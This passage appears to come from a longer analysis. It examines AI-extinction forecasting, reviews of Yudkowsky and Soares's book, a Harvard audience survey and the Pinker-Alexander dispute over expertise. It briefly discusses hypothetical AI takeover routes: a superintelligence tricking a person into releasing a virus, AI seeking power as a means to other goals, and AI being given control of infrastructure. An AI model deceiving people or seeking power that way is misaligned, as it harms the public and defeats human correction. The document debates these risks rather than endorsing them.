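The scenario places a rapid takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 months of predicted progress would take about 32 months at that speed (21/0.65). The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

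The authors graded their own predictions, which is better than no grading but leaves some room for generosity. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that at least one had been easy. A reader complained that one prediction, that companies would update their models "frequently", was too vague to grade. Misses in the numerical predictions are harder to excuse, and the authors reported several clear ones. The scenario ran about 50% too fast in the first year, which is still a fairly good result for a forecast that critics had dismissed as fantasy.

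Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling". A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

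Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but readers can't credit the authors both for predicting 2027 and for backing away from it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely and complained that many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. The authors' good record for 2025 is a reason to take their estimate seriously, but it isn't enough to establish which of these estimates is right.

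### Forecasts that nobody can score

The forecasts graded so far concern AI capabilities, company behavior or revenue. The most feared claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will kill everyone, and its accurate revenue forecasts are little evidence for that. Forecasters can't learn from mistakes about extinction as they can from mistakes about revenue.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will behave. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament even two fairly typical forecasts could differ by a factor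 of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

They argue that a track record can't solve this problem. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from ordinary scores that the first is better. They call such overestimates of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable".

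This is overstated. Their calculation spreads the questions evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, so very few of them test the difference. A tester could instead ask only about very unlikely events. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions would raise serious doubts about the forecasts. Their point about similar cases still holds, because someone good at estimating the chance of bank failures or earthquakes may be bad at estimating what a superintelligence would do.

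Hickman (2024) replies with a defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, where she discloses that she worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only vaguer than a number. She notes that nuclear escalation, like AI catastrophe, lacks a good set of past cases, but that it is still useful to think about what would make it more likely. She also thinks forecasters' records on shorter-term questions matter, because someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably understands it poorly.

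One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake. She imagines a person who puts AI extinction at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the person's original estimate should be at least ten times higher. Readers can find this inconsistency only because Hickman wrote down the numbers, which supports her case better than the example does.

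Hickman's reply shows that probabilities can clarify people's reasoning, but not that anyone's probability of extinction is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader at AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had written as if they could be.

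Specialists can still examine particular steps on the way to extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that the prediction of extinction isn't falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, addressed one version, in which AI designs a virus that kills everyone. He said a virus doesn't assemble itself from its parts, and a single error in temperature or sequence can ruin it. Larsen, of *AI 2027*, thought a much smarter AI could get around such obstacles by tricking a person into building and releasing the virus. Xing's training in microbiology is a good reason to trust him on how hard the laboratory work is, but neither of his doctorates covers how well a superintelligence could deceive the person doing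 it.

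## Reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

On 16 September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*, Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky made his case to general readers. The book was on the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks. His co-author, Nate Soares, is the president of MIRI and has a bachelor's degree, so neither man had much academic standing. Reviewers in several countries had to decide how to describe the two men and how much their credentials mattered.

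### How the publishers described the authors

Little, Brown's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls the pair "two artificial intelligence insiders". Its biography of Yudkowsky describes him as a founding researcher of "AGI alignment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything the human brain can). The biography names ten news outlets that have listed, interviewed or discussed him, and mentions a TED talk and close to 200,000 followers on X, but it leaves out his education. It lists press coverage where most writers of such a book would list a university post. Press coverage is a weak substitute, because a magazine may profile someone for being influential or strange without judging whether he is right.

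"Insiders" is also a loose description. Soares had worked at Microsoft and Google, but Huw Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, recommended the authors because, he wrote, people often dismiss warnings about AI as advertising, and these two "are not from the AI industry". Price's description is probably more useful to a reader, since it addresses the complaint that critics had made about the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

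Little, Brown's description of the book also uses that statement. It begins with the hundreds of machine-learning scientists who signed, then introduces Yudkowsky and Soares as two of the signatories. This is true, but the other signatures don't support the book's much stronger claim. According to Datta's (2026) Business Standard review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two men write in the book's introduction that they thought the sentence was a severe understatement.

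In Britain, Penguin's claims about Yudkowsky became slightly more modest. An early page for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called him "the founder of the field of AI alignment research", while the paperback's page calls him "a founding researcher". Both labels are fair to someone who worked on the problem before universities taught it, but they aren't evidence that his conclusions are correct.

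Yudkowsky also prepared for a wider audience. According to the New York Times profile that DT Next reprinted, he trimmed his beard, swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap, and removed an erotic fantasy novel from Amazon after a fan warned that it might put readers off. He had at first resisted being profiled because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities.

### Twenty-three endorsements

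The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints praise from 23 people, with eight listed under science and academia, five under national security and ten under other endorsements. The last group includes the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo, the musician Grimes and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier.

Only two of the eight in the first group, Bart Selman of Cornell and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin, are professors of computer science. The others are a physicist, an economist, a geneticist, a philosopher, a professor of labour studies, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. According to MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, at least five of the eight had already expressed worry about AI publicly, so their praise is little evidence that the book changed anyone's mind.

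Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the book a "clearly written and compelling account" of risks that advanced AI "could pose". A careful reader from another field can judge whether an argument is clear, and Bernanke may know more than most about how competing firms behave. But his expertise in economics gives him no special knowledge of what goals a trained AI would have. His "could" is also much weaker than the "will" in the book's central claim.

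Part of the book's argument is about whether governments would act in time, which the national security officials are better qualified to judge than the computer scientists. They didn't all accept the argument, though, so counting their names would overstate how many believe the title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said readers needn't agree with the prediction to find the book thought-provoking. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear security, thought the book made a compelling case for near-certain annihilation.

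The list is also selective. The writer of the MIRI post had passed the manuscript to many people, and the page of praise leaves out those who disliked it. It also leaves out some sympathisers, because many members of Congress, officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. In 2012 Karnofsky, as a funder, had looked for endorsements as a test of the institute, which told him it hadn't tried very hard to get them. This time it tried hard and succeeded, which shows that the subject had become more respectable but not by how much.

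MIRI asked supporters to order the book early and to encourage others to do the same. Aaronson passed on the request in his blog post *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, explaining that early orders would apparently improve the book's chances of making the bestseller lists. Its ranking therefore partly reflects Yudkowsky's existing following, but that following can't account for all of the attention the book received later. The publisher's description on the Apple Books page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the New Yorker's and the Guardian's lists of the best books of 2025. In a post for the first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio among the people who had praised the book, and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress that January.

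### What reviewers called Yudkowsky

Some reviewers gave him titles that usually go with a university education. *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's reprint of Grace Byron's Washington Post review, calls him a "philosopher and computer scientist". The Latvian news site bb.lv also calls him a philosopher in its Russian-language article *Искусственный сверхинтеллект уничтожит человечество, это только вопрос времени* ("Artificial superintelligence will destroy humanity, it is only a matter of time", 2026).

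Datta went furthest, calling Yudkowsky and Soares "AI scientists with serious credentials". He also referred to "Dr Soares", although Soares has no doctorate. The credentials he listed were that Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and worked early on alignment, and that Soares was MIRI's president and a long-time researcher. For outsiders, co-founding an institute is much weaker evidence of expertise than a university post, because founders don't have to be selected by anyone.

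Newspapers can also repeat a publisher's description of an author. El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026), a review of the Spanish edition, calls Yudkowsky one of the founding researchers of AGI alignment, which is almost exactly the wording of Little, Brown's author biography. Readers would naturally take this as the newspaper's own judgment.

The unfriendly labels in reviews had little to do with qualifications. The New Statesman's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) calls Yudkowsky a guru in its headline and says in the review that he is not "a serious person". The subheading of the Spectator's *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) calls the book's authors "AI aficionados", which makes them sound like amateur enthusiasts without mentioning a degree. Editors often write headlines and subheadings, so "guru" and "aficionados" may not be the reviewers' own choices.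 Lawfare's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) introduces Yudkowsky more neutrally as an influential co-founder of MIRI.

| Review or profile | Label for Yudkowsky | Lack of schooling, where it introduces him | Used against the argument? | Argument answered on its merits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT Next (New York Times profile) | "Doomsday preacher" and "central figure" | Left after eighth grade | No | Yes |
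| Watkins, New Statesman | "Guru", not "a serious person" | Left mainstream education at 11 | Not directly | Hardly |
| bb.lv | Philosopher and populariser of science | Finished neither school nor university | No | Briefly |
| Ball, Spectator | "AI aficionado" | Not mentioned | – | Yes |
| Datta, Business Standard | AI scientist "with serious credentials" | Not mentioned | – | Mostly accepts it |
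| El Español | A founding researcher of the field | Not mentioned | – | Mostly restates it |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal (Washington Post review) | "Philosopher and computer scientist" | Not mentioned | – | Partly |
| Kraus, Lawfare | "Influential co-founder" of MIRI | Not mentioned | – | Yes |

This sample is small and hand-picked, so we can't infer from its proportions how journalists in general treated the book. Still, none of the three pieces that mention his schooling gives it as a reason to reject the argument. bb.lv presents him as an example of an autodidact and, in the next sentence, as one of the most striking figures in AI research. The New York Times profile says some people dismiss him as "an extremist or a crank", but attributes this to his blunt predictions of doom.

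Watkins comes closest to using Yudkowsky's lack of credentials against him. He mocks Yudkowsky's account of himself as a brilliant child who outsmarted his teachers until he burned out at 11, and remarks that neither Yudkowsky nor his followers have read certain difficult modernist novels. But most of his criticisms have nothing to do with credentials. They concern things like Yudkowsky's admirers, his fan fiction and his fear of death.

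In his older interview for Scientific American, which includes a remark about "the arrogance of the autodidact", Horgan connected Yudkowsky's schooling with his writing more openly than any of the later reviewers in the table. But he opened with another example of a smart person who believed something preposterous: Francis Collins, then the director of the National Institutes of Health, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Since Horgan put one of America's most senior scientists in the same category, he would probably have found Yudkowsky's views on the Singularity preposterous even if Yudkowsky had a degree.

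By 2025 reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had less reason to dwell on Yudkowsky's lack of schooling. Hinton and Bengio had given similar warnings, and a major publisher had supplied a respectable description of him along with a Nobel laureate's praise. His lack of schooling may still have had effects that no review would reveal. An editor who thought him a crank could have ignored the book, and a reviewer might read an untrained writer less generously without admitting it. "Doomsayer" had also become a selling point. Penguin's promotional quotations for the book include one that calls him "one of the tech world's most influential doomsayers".

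### How they answered the argument

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* begins by saying that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Several reviewers tried to answer that question. Ball agreed that AI had developed faster than expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reason. But he objected that the book explains how easily a far more advanced AI could kill everyone while leaving out essential steps: how developers would get to such an AI, why every safeguard would fail, and why the AI would necessarily kill us. These are close to the extra claims needed to go from saying that AI "could be disastrous" to saying that it "will" be.

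Most of the book's replies to objections are comparisons. bb.lv reports one with an ice cube in water, which we know will melt even though we can't predict each molecule's path. The New York Times reporter asked Yudkowsky whether progress in understanding the insides of AI models had changed his mind, and he said it was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about "rocks falling off cliffs". Little, Brown's description of the book uses chess, where the best programs easily beat any human.

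These comparisons answer part of Ball's complaint, because we can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing the route to it. But people are confident about ice and rocks because they have watched them many times and have well-tested theories about them, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence. Chess is a better comparison, since it shows a stronger player winning with moves that the weaker one can't foresee. It doesn't show that an AI would be playing against us, which a sceptic about AI goals disputes.

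Ball was harsher about the authors' remedy. As he describes it, nuclear powers would monitor AI research and threaten to attack any country that pursued it, which he thought had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war. He added that the authors often admit to stepping outside their expertise but make "huge, confident recommendations" anyway. This criticism of their competence has nothing to do with degrees, because a professor of machine learning would be just as far outside their field when predicting how China would respond to an American attack on North Korea.

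Watkins said little about whether the claim was true, writing, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". He argued that the book was really about Yudkowsky's fear of death, which Watkins traced partly to the death of Yudkowsky's 19-year-old brother in 2004. Yudkowsky's reply to Horgan about psychoanalysing people also applies here, since an AI's goals don't depend on Yudkowsky's grief. Watkins also said that the book had dropped talk of "nuclear strikes on data centres", but the TIME essay had proposed airstrikes, not nuclear strikes, and Ball found military strikes in the book as well.

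Some writers who viewed the authors favourably also described the book inaccurately. El Español presents a sentence about making extinction risk a global priority as the book's emphatic conclusion, but that sentence comes from the 2023 statement, and the book demands a worldwide halt to AI development. Datta thought that the authors had serious credentials, but the headline of Datta's review refers to "sentient AI". Watkins, who thought that Yudkowsky wasn't serious, similarly writes that the AI in the book's fictional scenario becomes conscious. The book's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

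Shariatmadari (2025), reviewing the book for the Guardian, judged Yudkowsky by his record rather than his education. He recalled the failed prediction about nanotechnology and said that the authors didn't represent the scientific consensus. But he thought someone could be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and warned that we all have a motive to disbelieve the book. Considering the argument despite the author's poor record is sensible, and Garfinkel had likewise wanted people to take it seriously without deferring to Yudkowsky. But people who have spent decades warning of a disaster also have motives to believe in it, so readers should watch for bias on both sides.

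Clara Collier, who said she had waded through millions of words of AI safety debates, reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* for Asterisk, a magazine associated with effective altruism. She found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises that they never fully explain. In her view, its biggest weakness was that both men consistently fail to change their minds when the evidence changes, a diagnosis she credited to "a young blogger named Eliezer Yudkowsky". She was judging him by standards he had taught his own readers, which apply regardless of a person's education.

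Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was easy to read. bb.lv said a fifth-grader or a grandmother could follow it, Stephen Fry praised its "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable", and Ball compared its parables to a school play about road safety. The subheading of Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". The disagreement matters here because a self-taught author has to win readers mainly with the text, whereas Oxford's name may have encouraged some people to persist with Bostrom's much drier book.

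Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, described an older dispute about how to warn about AI. People who favour gradual measures believe a cautious tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI believes the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to someone who states the danger plainly. Alexander noticed that each side sincerely holds its position and also happens to think it makes better publicity. The book's sales don't show which approach works better, because MIRI combined the blunt title with endorsements from the kind of respectable people the cautious side doesn't want to lose.

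### An evening at Harvard

One small study measured how an audience responded to a talk about the book. On 11 March 2026 Soares discussed the book at a public event hosted by the Harvard Division of Science, the Harvard Library and the Harvard Book Store. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

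Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked attendees before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and they could match the before and after answers for 89.

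| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All matched respondents | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median gained 20 points by moving up only one range from 40–60%. Most respondents, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer.

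The proportion of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% afterwards. The question used the wording of the 2023 statement. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters agreed with that statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but people who attend an evening talk about this book are also unlikely to be typical.

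The movement among newcomers was probably not random. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. Only two self-described experts changed their answers, both downwards. That would happen by chance one time in four, so it is very weak evidence that experts found the case unconvincing.

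These calculations can rule out chance but can't identify what changed people's answers. The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a different talk or answered both surveys without hearing one. Some respondents may have felt expected to sound more worried after the talk, even though their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. If none of them changed their minds, the share of people who moved up falls from 33% to 22% (29 of 129). The speaker also co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin discuss most of these weaknesses in it.

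The talk may have persuaded newcomers more because people who already knew the argument heard little that was new. Newcomers may also have relied more on Harvard's name, since people who know a subject well have less need of such cues. Every respondent heard the same speaker at Harvard, so the study can't separate the effect of his argument from that of his standing or the university's. To do that, researchers would have to give the same talk to several similar audiences and vary what they told each one about the speaker and the university.

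## Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander and the charge of epistemic trespassing

In autumn 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI might exterminate humanity. Neither is a machine-learning researcher. Pinker studies language and the mind, and Alexander is a psychiatrist, so either could accuse the other of speaking outside his field. People on both sides had been making that accusation for years.

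### A challenge and a refusal

On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one such debate, and although his side won, he thought nobody had learned much from it. He also thought people should bet on predictions they can check, not on which speaker an audience will prefer.

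In his reply, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it hadn't been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage.

The two men had admired each other. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) rated Alexander's essays above 99% of the opinion pieces in mainstream media. In the open letter he still called his admiration immense, but he stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous" and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

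Alexander had once given similar advice to his own readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. In a passage quoted on a web page titled *Steven Pinker*, he told them to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and to evaluate the ideas. This follows Yudkowsky's rule that argument screens off authority. By 2026 Alexander was finding the rule harder to follow. He accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks on people who fear AI, an accusation Pinker said puzzled him. He also held Pinker's standing against him, asking how someone with the status of a top public intellectual could have written such things.

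### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker's letter made four arguments against the doom scenarios. The first is that they treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an omniscient AI. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

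Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point be more intelligent than people. He said his argument needed nothing more philosophical than that. He also argued from Pinker's own field, psychology. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g*, which Pinker has written about. Alexander cited similar findings in rats, primates and birds, and a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on a benchmark.

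A factor that explains 80% of the variance has a strong correlation with the scores, √0.8 or about 0.89. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.89 standard deviations above average on a given test, with a remaining spread of √0.2, or about 0.45. It would fall below average on that test only about 2% of the time, so "good at some problems but not others" poorly describes how AI models differ from one another.

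It may still describe well how models differ from people, because the study compares models only with each other. Alexander accepts that AI is currently "spiky", meaning better than people at many things and worse at others. He expects it to surpass people even at the things it does worst if it keeps improving.

He also compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof paper co-written by Ben Garfinkel, who later criticized deference to Yudkowsky. The paper argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "larger" has no clear meaning: a snake is long but low, and a bubble has a large surface but little in it. A cruise ship is nevertheless larger than a person. The spoof works well against the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless.

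It doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. If waiting for experimental results takes up a fifth of a research project's time, a machine that thinks infinitely fast can make the project at most five times faster. David Thorstad had made a similar point about bottlenecks. Waiting for experiments limits how quickly an AI could gain new knowledge, but an AI that already knows enough to be dangerous needn't wait.

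### Pinker's statements of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Alexander then claimed that Pinker had seemed to think further progress implausible with each generation of language models, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

The 2022 case comes from an email discussion about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of small ones. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that the early models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, which GPT-4 could do. Alexander had predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes, and he reports that Pinker guessed they wouldn't.

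In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

The 2022 statement was clearly wrong, if Alexander describes it fairly. The 2023 remark is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests. Someone can doubt that a technology will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve, and whether AI has improved exponentially depends on the measure. For example, a test score that can't go above 100% can't grow exponentially for long.

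Pinker has conceded part of this. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* ("Harvard psychologist: hyping 'AI doom' does not help to deal with the risks; safety engineering should proceed prudently"). That article, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report by the AI news site The Decoder on Pinker's open letter.

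His record is a good reason to discount his forecasts of what AI will be able to do, just as Yudkowsky's record is a reason to discount his percentages, but it has little bearing on whether a very capable AI would harm anyone. The 2022 discussion also gives little support for choosing between forecasters by their field. Davis is a computer scientist who has worked on AI for decades, yet Alexander, a psychiatrist, forecast the next models better than Davis's side did. However, this is a single dispute among six people, and Alexander himself is the source for who won.

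### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker also thinks that stories such as the paperclip maximiser, a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He had earlier mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quoted the phrase and thought it showed that Pinker hadn't understood the other side.

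As a psychologist, Pinker is well placed to say that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate traits. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, so the two largely agree on this point. They disagree about the next step, instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI may seek power because it is useful for other goals, even if the AI doesn't enjoy it. Similarly, a developer can drain a marsh to build houses without having anything against the frogs. Another commenter was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence or with corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The complaint seems fair when applied to Pinker's remark about alpha males.

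IT之家 adds in an editorial note that the paperclip story assumes an AI that fanatically pursues one goal. This is a better objection, since an AI with many goals might have some that restrain the others. But it isn't decisive, because money and computing power are useful for most sets of goals, as they are for most single goals.

### Pinker's long answer

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) answered Alexander at length. He began with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI exterminates humanity, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He also pointed out that 2027, which the scenario's authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he added that their median dates were later. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because 2027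 was their date for AI's rapid takeoff, and even in the story people survive until 2030.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) scores the dispute in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and has Pinker beating Alexander by two and a half to one. Though satirical, it identifies several of their disagreements. It has Pinker calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". Pinker is also reassured that AI needs chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things.

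The phrase about moods describes many extinction estimates well, and Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint more soberly. But someone who says "one in five to one in three" is claiming very little precision. "Preposterous" is also an estimate, and it is harder to check because Pinker could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

The disagreement about chips and electricity has little to do with psychology or psychiatry. Whether companies will let AI systems run factories and power stations depends mostly on costs, competition and law. Someone who studies supply chains would have more to offer here than either man.

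Pinker and Alexander were closer on policy than their language suggests. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. It reports that Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

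### What a trespasser lacks

Pinker had accused the other side of trespassing long before 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he complained that discussions of AI's threat to existence were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology, the history of technology". He wrote that the people involved started with a couple of assumptions and built a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

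This is almost a definition of what Nathan Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. Pinker is an expert in perhaps two of the five fields he lists, and any requirement that his opponents have expertise in all five would apply to him too.

Ballantyne's best-known example of a trespasser is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Ballantyne distinguishes between trespassers who have the skills to assess a field's evidence but haven't read it, those who have read it but lack the skills, and those who have neither the evidence nor the skills.

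Gaps in knowledge are quicker to fix than gaps in skill. The commenters complained that Pinker hadn't taken in the literature, which an able person can put right in a few weeks. A blogger who reads every machine-learning paper may still be unable to tell whether an experiment's result depends on a poor choice of test, and learning to do that takes much longer. Pinker accuses the rationalists of ignoring the evidence of "real AI" and of stacking one assumption on another. The second charge is a criticism of a skill they pride themselves on.

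### Three defences

Ballantyne considers three replies that an accused trespasser might make, and he doubts that many trespassers can support them.

One reply to the charge of trespassing is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Yudkowsky could have said this about AI risk with some justification in 2006, when little had been written about it. Critics of the doom argument still say something similar when they call it science fiction. This reply is hard to make honestly, because people who don't know a field are badly placed to say that it contains nothing useful.

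Another reply is that the speaker's own field settles the question, and Pinker's argument about domination takes this form. If psychology showed that only creatures shaped by natural selection seize resources, nobody would need to consult a machine-learning researcher. But psychology can't show that, because it has studied only creatures shaped by natural selection.

The last reply is that the speaker's skills transfer to the new field. This is the natural defence for Alexander and for rationalists generally, who believe that careful reasoning about probability helps with almost any subject. It may be true, but people can overestimate how well their skills transfer, and feeling competent is little evidence of competence. The best test is a record in the new field. Alexander's success in 2022 is some evidence for him, though a handful of correct forecasts about language models is a small sample.

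All three replies begin by admitting the trespass. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's Wrong with Epistemic Trespassing?* (2022), thinks an account of the fault should also cover experts who never acknowledge that they have left their field. That is surely the more common case, and it misleads an audience most, because listeners who trust a psychologist on language can't tell his knowledge of language from his guesses about language models. Someone who says "I'm outside my field here" at least gives them a reason to check elsewhere.

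### Accusations in each direction

Several of the speakers in this dispute have made claims that go well beyond the subjects they know best.

| Speaker and claim | What the speaker knows well | What the claim also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker: language models won't overcome their early failures | Human language and cognition | How performance changes as models grow |
| Alexander: AI has something like general intelligence | Psychiatry | Psychometrics and machine learning |
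| Hinton: AI systems are already conscious | Neural networks | Philosophy of mind |
| Kaplan: AI extinction is a made-up risk | AI technology | Security, politics and the history of ideas |
| Yudkowsky: the Bank of Japan got its policy wrong | Arguments about AI | Monetary economics |

Hinton is the most distinguished of these trespassers. He told the British broadcaster Andrew Marr in January 2025 that he believed AI was already conscious. He asked Marr to imagine having one of his neurons replaced with a device that behaved identically. Marr would still be conscious, and Hinton suggested that this would remain true as more neurons were replaced.

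Philosophers have argued about versions of this thought experiment for decades. Hinton's expertise helps him judge the premise that a device could do a neuron's job. But even if the reasoning is sound, it applies only to a machine that copies a brain neuron by neuron, and a language model is very different from that. Someone with no knowledge of neural networks can spot this gap. Hinton may still be right about consciousness, but his Nobel Prize is weak evidence that he is.

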